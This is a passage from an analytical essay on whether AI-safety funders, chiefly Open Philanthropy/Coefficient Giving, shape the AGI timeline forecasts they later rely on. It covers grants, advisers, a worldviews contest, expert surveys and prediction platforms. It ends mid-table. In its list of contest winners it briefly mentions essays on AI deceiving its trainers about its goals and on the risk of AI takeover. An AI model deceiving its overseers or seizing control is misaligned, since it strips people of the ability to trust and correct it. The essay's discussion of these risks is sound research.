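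Forecasters can also influence each other without funding each other. In Samotsvety (2022), Lifland ranked the people whose forecasts of AI's risk to humanity he took seriously. His top category, which he placed above Samotsvety's own combined forecast, included Cotra and Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy. That post was about risk, so he may have trusted them less on dates. Samotsvety's later forecast of AGI also drew on its members' time using the latest AI systems and on Microsoft's talks about a large new investment in OpenAI (Samotsvety 2023). Going by grants alone, Samotsvety would seem more independent of Open Philanthropy than the survey of AI researchers, but the content of its forecasts was probably less independent.

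The five groups in the review count as five independent sources if their errors are uncorrelated. They count as 2.8 if every pair has an error correlation of 0.2, and as 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5. Grant records can help identify where errors might be correlated, but they don't measure the correlation.

### Urgency without the funder's money

If Coefficient Giving's money were the main cause of urgency, groups that don't receive it should be calmer. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, is a useful test. In its fundraising appeal, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, the group advertises its independence from Open Philanthropy and from AI companies. In the discussion below the appeal, it says Open Philanthropy will not fund it "for political reasons". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, its director, Holly Elmore, accuses Open Philanthropy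 of rejecting the idea of a pause in 2023 to serve the interests of Anthropic, an AI company. This is only Elmore's account, and a funder could refuse such a campaign for other reasons, such as doubting it would work.

PauseAI US is at least as urgent as the groups that Coefficient Giving supports, but it makes little use of forecasts. Elmore has argued on the EA Forum that the danger has been too great and too close for years, and that a campaign for a pause makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten. Elmore also thinks that people give up good projects because they worry too much about finishing before some median date. An organisation with this view doesn't need Cotra's median or anyone else's. A funder would therefore be wrong to treat its urgency as evidence for any particular timeline, even though the opinion is independent of the funder's grants.

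The global PauseAI group does cite forecasts. Its *Timelines to AGI* gives Metaculus's 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by 2027, along with date ranges from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two computer scientists who won the Turing Award for their work on AI. Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043, and Hinton's ends in 2053. Open Philanthropy paid to improve one of these three sources, Metaculus, which 80,000 Hours also cites. Bengio and Hinton do not work for any of the forecasting organisations in the table, and both had strong reputations long before AI safety became a funded field.

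The AI Futures Project published one of the earliest dates of any prominent AI forecast without a listed grant from Coefficient Giving. Its fundraising appeal, also titled "AI Futures Project", argues that society isn't ready for AGI and that many influential people are barely paying attention to it. The appeal presents the organisation's own scenario, *AI 2027*, as evidence of what it can do. The organisation has an obvious interest in that forecast's success, but that interest does not come from Coefficient Giving.

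These groups do have some shared funders. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant from the institute, which also campaigns about the dangers of AI, and Elmore names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as another supporter. That fund has also supported Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project. Looking only at Coefficient Giving would miss this second shared funder, though the listed sums are much smaller. Epoch AI, for example, lists $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and more than $26 million from Coefficient Giving.

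EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with a different kind of appeal. It quoted Coefficient Giving's explanation of why Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were spending faster, and argued that AI needed a "similar surge". Its evidence for urgency was a funder's decision to spend, and its argument did not depend on anyone's AI timeline. The theory of cascades suggests that such decisions are easier to copy than forecast dates. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's spending may not notice that it was partly a response to an expected wave of new donors.

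This comparison covers only a handful of organisations, and they were asking for different things, but it is evidence against the idea that a group needs Coefficient Giving's grants to express urgency. PauseAI US and the AI Futures Project do so without them. It is harder to show that the groups are intellectually separate, since their leaders read the same forums and the global PauseAI group's leaders cite a forecast from a platform funded by Coefficient Giving.

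### Describing the whole community

The most direct academic study of these connections is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared values and habits through which a group decides what it knows. They examine web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that people who meet through one of these are drawn into the others. Their hypothetical example is a student who reads about AI risk in a university club, learns from the forums which research matters, and then takes a job at an AI company and spreads the same ideas there. They say this is close to the experience of many real people.

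Much of the evidence about timelines fits this description. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and reviews forecasts, Open Philanthropy has run a prize contest about its own views, and the deference survey recruited its respondents on the forums. Outsiders can also notice habits that members take for granted, such as asking one another for their timelines in casual conversation.

But a description can't distinguish a feedback loop from a common cause or selection, since people would share forums and prizes in all three cases. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in depth the parallel community that studies AI's present harms, which has its own research networks. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or just typical of a small academic field. Their claim that several overlapping communities form one coherent whole can also be challenged, since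 members disagree by decades about timelines and, as Elmore's dispute with Open Philanthropy shows, about what to do. One LessWrong reader complained that the paper's opening describes many things without making its main finding clear.

Transformer makes a similar case through interviews. It describes funders and researchers working in the same few buildings and often sharing friends, homes and partners, and warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Researchers told the publication that this closeness is also efficient, because messaging someone you know is quicker than vetting a stranger. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. So at least one prominent criticism of the circle came from inside it, which suggests that the funder is willing to hear disagreement.

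No study seems to have measured the whole citation network for AI timelines the way Greenberg did for a single claim about muscle disease. Nor has anyone linked the evidence on deference to the evidence on funding. Clarke's team published the survey responses without names, so nobody can look up how many of the people who deferred to Cotra were supported by Open Philanthropy grants at the time.

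## What funders say changes their timelines

A funder's staff are best placed to say whether grantees' warnings changed their minds. Karnofsky explained his reasoning at length in 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, and two leaders of Coefficient Giving explained theirs in 2026. Karnofsky relied heavily on the judgment of a few friends. The two leaders mostly cite what AI systems can do, although they get some of that evidence through organisations they fund.

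### The advisers behind the 10% estimate

When Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, he gave little weight to expert surveys. The one he found most useful, a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, implied a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). But he suspected the respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who agree to answer such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

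Karnofsky gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early-career AI researchers, and he described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They were listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. Three more young researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky came to think that the list might not be very long, that better deep learning might solve many of the problems, and that none of them clearly needed a decade of trial and error. The participants' combined estimates implied a chance of at least 10% within 20 years. He wrote that if the advisers had given different odds, he could have assigned "a much lower probability".

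By Karnofsky's own account, his timeline depended on the beliefs of a handful of people he trusted. Outsiders could not check it because he had not documented most of the conversations behind it, and he did not expect readers to find the estimate very convincing without that documentation.

All three advisers were later connected in some way to the funder's grants. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year. Amodei's sister, now the president of Anthropic, is married to Karnofsky. Olah helped pay for a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, and Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* records that the funder added $25,000 in March 2017. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1.1 million for research he led. Good Ventures'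 *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a further $2.6 million in 2025 for the laboratory's computing.

Grant records don't show all of these connections. Open Philanthropy also paid for AI forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned, but it seems to have paid the forecasting company, Hypermind, directly. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* searched Open Philanthropy's grants and found none that seemed to cover the forecasts.

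These payments came after the advice, and the advisers can't have been repeating Karnofsky's estimate, because he was using their views to form it. It looks more like the funder selected people who were already worried. That would become double counting only if the funder later treated the same people's continuing worry as new evidence for the 10%.

### An echo chamber, and an attempt to get out of it

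In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky himself listed the risk that an "echo chamber" was distorting Open Philanthropy's thinking, with its closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforcing its view that AI was important. He considered this concern real but not fatal.

His team had tried to test that view by asking to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Of these, 25 agreed, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and became slightly more positive about its plans. However, a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the subject. Some may also have been reluctant to tell a possible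 future funder that its plans were misguided. The exercise was still a better check than asking grantees would have been.

Karnofsky also foresaw that money could encourage claims of urgency. He worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to talk about the misuse of AI, "they'd have incentives to attract as much attention as possible". His concern was that this might lead governments to regulate too early. He did not discuss whether the same people might also mislead the funder.

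Personal trust had a lot of influence on Open Philanthropy's decisions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that the organisation had deliberately put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. The longer document behind that post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes his changes of mind about AI risk and about the ideas and people of effective altruism as "interrelated". His growing respect for the people who worried about AI risk may have led him to take it more seriously, or the influence may have run the other way.

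Open Philanthropy trusted some of the people worried about AI, but not all of them. It gave MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations about their research agenda", according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. It then raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. The reservations were about MIRI's research, not its timelines, but the grants show that Open Philanthropy would fund an organisation without adopting its outlook.

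### The timelines scare of 2017

An episode in 2017 provides a rough test of whether warnings influenced Open Philanthropy. In the EA Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, William MacAskill recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare". The success of DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already frightened people when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that powerful AI was about five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years.

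The funder's published forecasts barely moved after such warnings, which suggests that it did not readily treat them as evidence. In both 2016 and 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He has since written that the 2021 forecast also reflects his view over the several years before it. Cotra's median, published three years after the scare, was 2050. In the feedback equation, *b*, the number of years the funder's timeline moves for each year its grantees' timelines move, seems to have been small.

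The test could miss a change in Karnofsky's view. He published "at least 10%", so he could have moved from 12% to 25% without having to revise that estimate.

### Coefficient Giving's reasons in 2026

By 2026 the funder's leaders said they had changed their minds substantially. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that he was struck by how much more accurate people with short AGI timelines had been than he was. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and had doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half expected AI progress to slow, but it hadn't. He now regards rapid progress as the default, though he notes that investors also inflate bubbles by extrapolating from the recent past.

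Berger's evidence included Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can do, and a Forecasting Research Institute study which found that AI had reached benchmarks (standard tests) sooner than most forecasters predicted. Epoch AI and the institute depend on Coefficient Giving for much of their money, so grantees were supplying evidence that shortened their funder's timelines. But this is a weak case of the loop, because Epoch AI's index combines test results, which depend on how well AI systems perform and not on what the funder believes. A grantee's opinion is different because it can simply repeat the funder's.

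Berger's letter also suggests that Coefficient Giving will need outsiders more in future. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who wrote its best-known reports on AI, all left in 2025. Berger was glad that organisations such as Forethought and METR could continue this kind of work, and said that Coefficient Giving could pay for some of it. The funder used to write its own forecasts, but it will increasingly read those of former colleagues, some of whom it supports.

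Oehlsen's 2026 post on scaling up came about six months after the letter. It gives the amounts that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | Amount committed | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times as much |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | at least 2.8 times as much |

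It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Oehlsen gives several reasons for the hurry, and they differ in how easily they could carry grantees' views back to the funder:

| Reason | Could it carry grantees' views back? |
|---|---|
| Many experts expect transformative AI sooner than they did | Yes, if the experts include grantees or rely on forecasts the funder paid for. Oehlsen does not name them. |
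| AI capabilities have advanced rapidly | Partly. Grantees help to choose what to measure, but the AI systems determine the results. |
| AI agents now write software, and Oehlsen uses AI every day | Hardly. She can judge these for herself. |
| AI companies' revenue has grown at an unprecedented rate | Hardly. It depends on their customers. |
| People who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct | Partly. Some are grantees or former staff, but events have supported them. |
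| Many new donors may arrive | No. It is a reason to expand whatever the timeline. |

Double counting is most likely to enter through the experts' opinions, and its size depends on how much weight Oehlsen gave them. Suppose her median moved six years earlier, a third of that move came from experts' opinions, and half of those experts had got their dates from the funder. Double counting would then account for one of the six years. These numbers are invented, but double counting could be the main cause of the move only if her other reasons hardly mattered to her.

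Funders can reasonably give more weight to people whose forecasts have done well, which is different from counting how many people agree. But "people with short timelines" is a loosely defined group. MacAskill thinks the researchers behind the 2017 scare were remarkably perceptive about what would drive progress, but that their five-year timeline was obviously too short. A funder that remembers only what they got right will come to trust short timelines too much.

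The expected donors probably explain a good part of the growth in spending. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, where AI timelines are a much less obvious reason to hurry. Berger adds that Good Ventures, its largest funder, is eager to give faster. Oehlsen thinks most of the AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

Beliefs about timelines also do not explain why the plans for 2026 changed during the year. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. He already took short timelines seriously, but grantmakers had little time, and some teams planned to use it to create organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By late summer, Oehlsen's teams were approving grants much faster, and a typical grant needed only the agreement of the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person.

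### Asking grantees for bigger plans

Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to think about how they could spend more. Oehlsen is especially proud of cases where grantmakers persuaded grantees to propose bigger plans. One was Redwood Research, for which the grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation.

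This could create a feedback loop in spending even if nobody's timeline changes. Oehlsen treats the rising total as a proxy for the number of exciting opportunities her teams are finding. But if a funder asks for larger proposals, receives them and approves them, part of the rise comes from its own request. Treating the whole rise as a sign of growing need would mean counting that request as evidence of need.

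Two things limit this. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and Oehlsen does not think every organisation should grow. Berger also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost as subcontractors. Still, as Coefficient Giving's money helps organisations like Epoch AI grow, more of the people who study AI timelines for a living will depend on that money, and the "many experts" will become less independent.

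### From a forecast to a grant

The Forecasting Research Institute's work is a documented example of forecasts influencing grants. Coefficient Giving has commissioned research from the institute to inform its grantmaking. The institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, also helped inspire a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. The tournament's forecasts implied that AI systems would soon do so well on most existing benchmarks that the tests would stop being informative. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effect on the world.

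The public write-up of the call cites the tournament. The institute says the funder told it that the tournament influenced the funder's decision, but the institute has an interest in showing that its work matters.

In this example a grantee's work changed what its funder paid for, but not by arguing for urgency. The superforecasters' late AGI forecasts gave Open Philanthropy a reason to want better tests. Those tests could support either early or late dates. The commissioned research is mostly private, so outsiders can't tell whether it included forecasts of transformative AI or changed anyone's mind about them.

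### Keeping opinions from grantees

An Open Philanthropy staff member declined to give an opinion to a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The researcher was frustrated and objected that the centre's staff were "very opinionated" and would not simply adopt the funder's beliefs. The researcher later wrote that Open Philanthropy's admirers underestimate how much they defer to it.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, remembers staff telling MIRI which views to address. Both accounts could be true, since they involve different grantees and perhaps different staff. Even when staff keep quiet in meetings, grantees can learn much of the funder's view from the long reports it has published on the same question. In 2026 the funder is no longer trying to hide its view. Oehlsen writes in a public post that transformative AI may arrive soon and that bigger plans are welcome.

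Some people close to the funder had other reasons for secrecy. One participant in the 2025 dispute recalled a private 2018 talk given by roughly two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in without convincing them that it was dangerous.

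Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships with possible grantees, including friendships. The policy allows such grants because the funder believes that ruling them out would make it miss some of its best opportunities. Disclosure can reduce favouritism in grants, but it doesn't address a friend's influence on a staff member's timeline. Since 2017 the funder has kept most of these disclosures internal, so outsiders can't use them to trace that influence.

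### The contest to change the funder's mind

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest on AI timelines and risk. It said it wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI" and credited the FTX Future Fund with starting a similar competition.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winning entries, which shared $225,000:

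- $50,000 each went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will make a sudden and dangerous leap.
- $37,500 each went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of AI deceiving its trainers about its goals below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable cases.
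- $25,000 each went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, who argued that allowing properly for uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

The judges did not endorse everything in these essays. They sometimes disagreed with the conclusion but liked how clearly the author had argued for it. Schukraft added that a different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners.

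Yudkowsky later complained that all the money had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, although events were moving the other way. He thought outsiders could have predicted this, and suggested that forecast organisers could learn from such signals which kind of disagreement the funder wanted to fund.

The complaint has more support on risk than on timelines. Ted Sanders, who entered the contest, pointed out in the discussion of the results that only one of the six winners was about the date of transformative AI. One winner is too few to show a preference for late dates, even counting the separate prize for the XPT. Another entrant, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that the flaws in Bio Anchors should lead people to expect AI sooner. He did not win, but the judges may have found other entries better.

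Schukraft had already replied to the point about risk. The judges wanted the best challenges to the funder's view, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. This explains only part of the pattern, because someone who thought the funder too relaxed would also have been challenging its view.

One of Yudkowsky's critics replied differently in 2025, arguing that a funder that secretly wanted support could just as well prefer forecasters more alarmed than itself, who would make its own views look moderate. A theory that could explain either result needs more evidence than one contest and one tournament. The critic also believed that Open Philanthropy held the contest only because the Future Fund had started one and then collapsed.

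The contest counts against the claimed loop, at least for 2023. If Yudkowsky is right, the funder rewarded reassuring arguments when the loop would have led it to reward urgent ones. If Schukraft is right, the entries had little effit either way. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that he would not describe the winners as "collectively moving our views a ton", and that staff disagreed with each other. He didn't say how much any judge's estimate had changed.

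A contest meant to reduce deference can also increase it. Zach Stein-Perlman thought several of the winning essays were weak and worried that people would trust them because a prestigious funder had chosen them.

### Other funders, and the limits of stated reasons

Other large funders of AI safety have published much less about what moves their timelines. The Future Fund's contest shows that it wanted criticism, but the fund closed before it could act on much of it. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other donors who support AI safety. If those donors come to share its timelines, Coefficient Giving would be mistaken to count their agreement as independent support.

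Even a sincere explanation can leave out the cause that mattered most. Oehlsen doesn't say how much each of her reasons mattered, and she was writing partly to recruit staff and people to found new organisations. AI companies' revenue growth is more likely to persuade those readers than hearing that the funder's friends are worried, whichever influenced her more. She also praises three long-serving colleagues for working on these problems well before the rest of the world caught up. Years of conversation with them may have shaped how she sees recent progress, though neither she nor they could easily say how much.

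The timing of her change of mind doesn't settle the question either, because AI advanced quickly between 2022 and 2026 while safety organisations' warnings also grew louder. The 2017 scare is more useful because the warnings were out of proportion to the progress, but we can compare only the forecasts that staff published.

A participant in the 2025 dispute suggested a partial solution to the difficulty of checking what people privately believed. People could publish a hash of a forecast, which is a string of characters computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. When they later released the text, anyone could check that it matched the hash. If funders' staff had done this before and after reading each major grantee report, outsiders could now see which reports were followed by changes in their timelines.

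## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

One way to test for a common cause is to compare the AI timelines that Coefficient Giving's staff have published with those of people who don't depend on its grants. The comparison is rough because each survey or platform asks about a different event, safety funders have paid for several of them, and some respondents work for grantees.

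### AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its newest released results are from October 2023. Grace, who leads the survey, promised the 2024 results soon in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, but they had not appeared as of June 2026. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people and paid the 2,778 who took part (15%) $50 each.

Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues report these dates for a 50% chance:

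| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart. The order of the questions may be one reason. People in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

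How the question was asked also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (by 2057). Both of Cotra's medians, 2040 and 2050, fall in that range, so we can't tell from the survey which of them AI researchers would have agreed with.

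Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Even the group that gave later answers in 2023 expected this sooner than respondents had in 2022.

People who cite the results can also get the definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites Grace and colleagues for the gap of 69 years, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. This much easier standard comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. A reader of the review would think that researchers expected AI to meet the easier standard in 2047.

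AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part, as Grace acknowledges. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety researchers would presumably be among them. Suppose that entire group put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 90%. Without them, the average chance would fall from 50% to about 46%, which would move the median only a few years later. Other gaps in the sample made the survey's forecast later. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia expected AI sooner but were less likely than average to respond.

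Grace doubts that the survey is biased to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. But it might be easy to find because funders like the results. The results of the 2023 survey are better evidence against bias, because both of its dates were later than 2040, which was Cotra's published median when Open Philanthropy paid for the survey.

The older survey is useful because its respondents answered before Bio Anchors existed and so could not have taken a date from it. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) republished answers they had collected in 2012 and 2013. The median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050. Cotra's first median, seven years later, was at the late end of that range.

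### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same people every month, so it can show whether individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly can't. Its experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

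In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their median year was 2047.

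The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we treat the expert medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (half of 80%), and it does not reach 50% until about 2057. The question also asks when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which might be a few years after it arrives.

Even so, LEAP's experts seem more cautious than the AI researchers were in 2023. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, so it should be easier to meet than the researchers' "every task" standard. LEAP's experts still gave a later date, even though they answered after nearly three more years of progress.

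The institute had not asked about AGI in this form before, so there is no earlier date to compare. But it repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The answers use Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity a "technology of the century" (level 8) and agriculture a "technology of the millennium" (level 9). Among the experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

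The change was smaller than it sounds. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Turnover can't explain the rise, because the same people answered both times. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, from 7.50 to 7.89. They probably have weaker ties to AI safety than the experts, which counts in favour of a common cause.

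LEAP is only partly independent of Coefficient Giving, because the funder supports the institute and the panel's policy researchers include people from Epoch AI. Other policy researchers on the panel come from the Brookings Institution, RAND and AI Now, a group better known for its work on AI's present harms. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors, whose careers don't depend on AI safety grants.

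The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported one of its survey results. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress by 2030, but *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answers as the chance of each scenario, including a 23% chance of very rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. A panelist who predicts that 23% of experts will pick a scenario may consider the scenario itself much more or less likely than that.

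### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its users can change their forecasts whenever they like. Its main AGI question asks when someone will announce a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robotic equipment;
- answer 90% of the questions in a broad set of academic tests, with at least 75% in every subject;
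- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Language models have made the last two conditions look easy. The date now depends mostly on robotics and on whether somebody organises a suitable conversation test. A second question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier conditions and an earlier median. The 2027 date that the global PauseAI group cites comes from this question. Critics of the weaker definition argue that a system could meet every condition without being generally intelligent, or that the question might never resolve because its conditions are ambiguous.

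In 2020, the median forecast for Metaculus's main question was after mid-century. Grace and colleagues report a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The question's conditions stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the change. But the people answering it changed, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the median can move because different users have become active.

Metaculus users don't have to say where they work, so their overlap with the AI safety community is hard to measure. A similar volunteer forecasting survey from 2025 gives some idea of who takes part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey's typical participant as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and thinks the consequences could be horrible, and it says such views are fairly common in AI safety. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI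 will progress in 2026* reports that the group's median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. If Metaculus attracts the same sort of people to its AGI questions, its early dates partly reflect the safety community's own views.

Forecasting platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The longest-range forecasts were made years in advance, but users get much less feedback on a forecast of AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and they have no series of earlier AGIs to learn from.

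Betting with real money would give people a stronger reason to be careful, but the price of a bet on AGI would be hard to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030. Someone might think this is 50% likely, but see only an 80% chance that the money would be paid and still be useful in a world with AGI. They should value the contract at 40 cents. An observer who took that price as a probability would underestimate the buyer's confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

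### Who gives early dates

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Connection to AI safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, but few respondents work on safety |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | Same survey |
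| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Coefficient Giving supports the organiser, and some panelists work for grantees |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Coefficient Giving supports the organiser |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI, including robotics | 2031 | Open Philanthropy funded the platform, and many users may be interested in AI safety |
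| National security professionals | Published September 2026 | AGI | 2032 | Future of Life Institute supported the survey |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Many lead or advise grantees |

The last two groups gave almost the same date. The AI safety leaders were 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival. The other group was the policymakers, military planners and technical experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Their median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040.

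People can evidently come to expect AGI in the early 2030s without working in AI safety. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey and was a partner in it. People who already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. The respondents' agreement with the safety leaders is some evidence that early dates are common outside the funder's circle, but it would be stronger evidence if the survey had no such partner.

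LEAP's experts expect AGI about 17 years later than the safety leaders do. Selecting people with earlier timelines could produce most of that gap. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive between 2039 and 2065. In a normal distribution, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 19 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts contributed about as much to the variation in their forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty. If that is also true of AGI dates, the experts' medians have a standard deviation of about 19 years too. The half of the panel with earlier medians would then have an average median of about 2035.

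This calculation is rough because Murphy and colleagues' finding is an average over many questions and the two groups may have defined AGI differently. But it means safety leaders could have arrived at their early dates without anyone persuading them.

The funder paid for much of the evidence against its past and present leaders' timelines. Karnofsky's median is now about 2031, and Oehlsen thinks transformative AI may arrive soon, but the institute they helped to fund reports medians of 2047 and 2050. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell "far short" of what AI company leaders were warning about.

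Funding is a reason to be suspicious of a result that suits the funder, but a poor reason to dismiss one that doesn't, since any pressure to please the funder would have made that result less likely.

### When forecasters change direction

If a feedback loop were driving timelines, forecast dates would tend to keep moving in the same direction. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, plots how the dates given by 14 forecasters and the Metaculus community changed between 2023 and April 2026, which makes it possible to check for this pattern. FutureSearch looked for forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it acknowledges that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

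Their dates changed direction twice:

| Period | Direction | Exceptions and examples |
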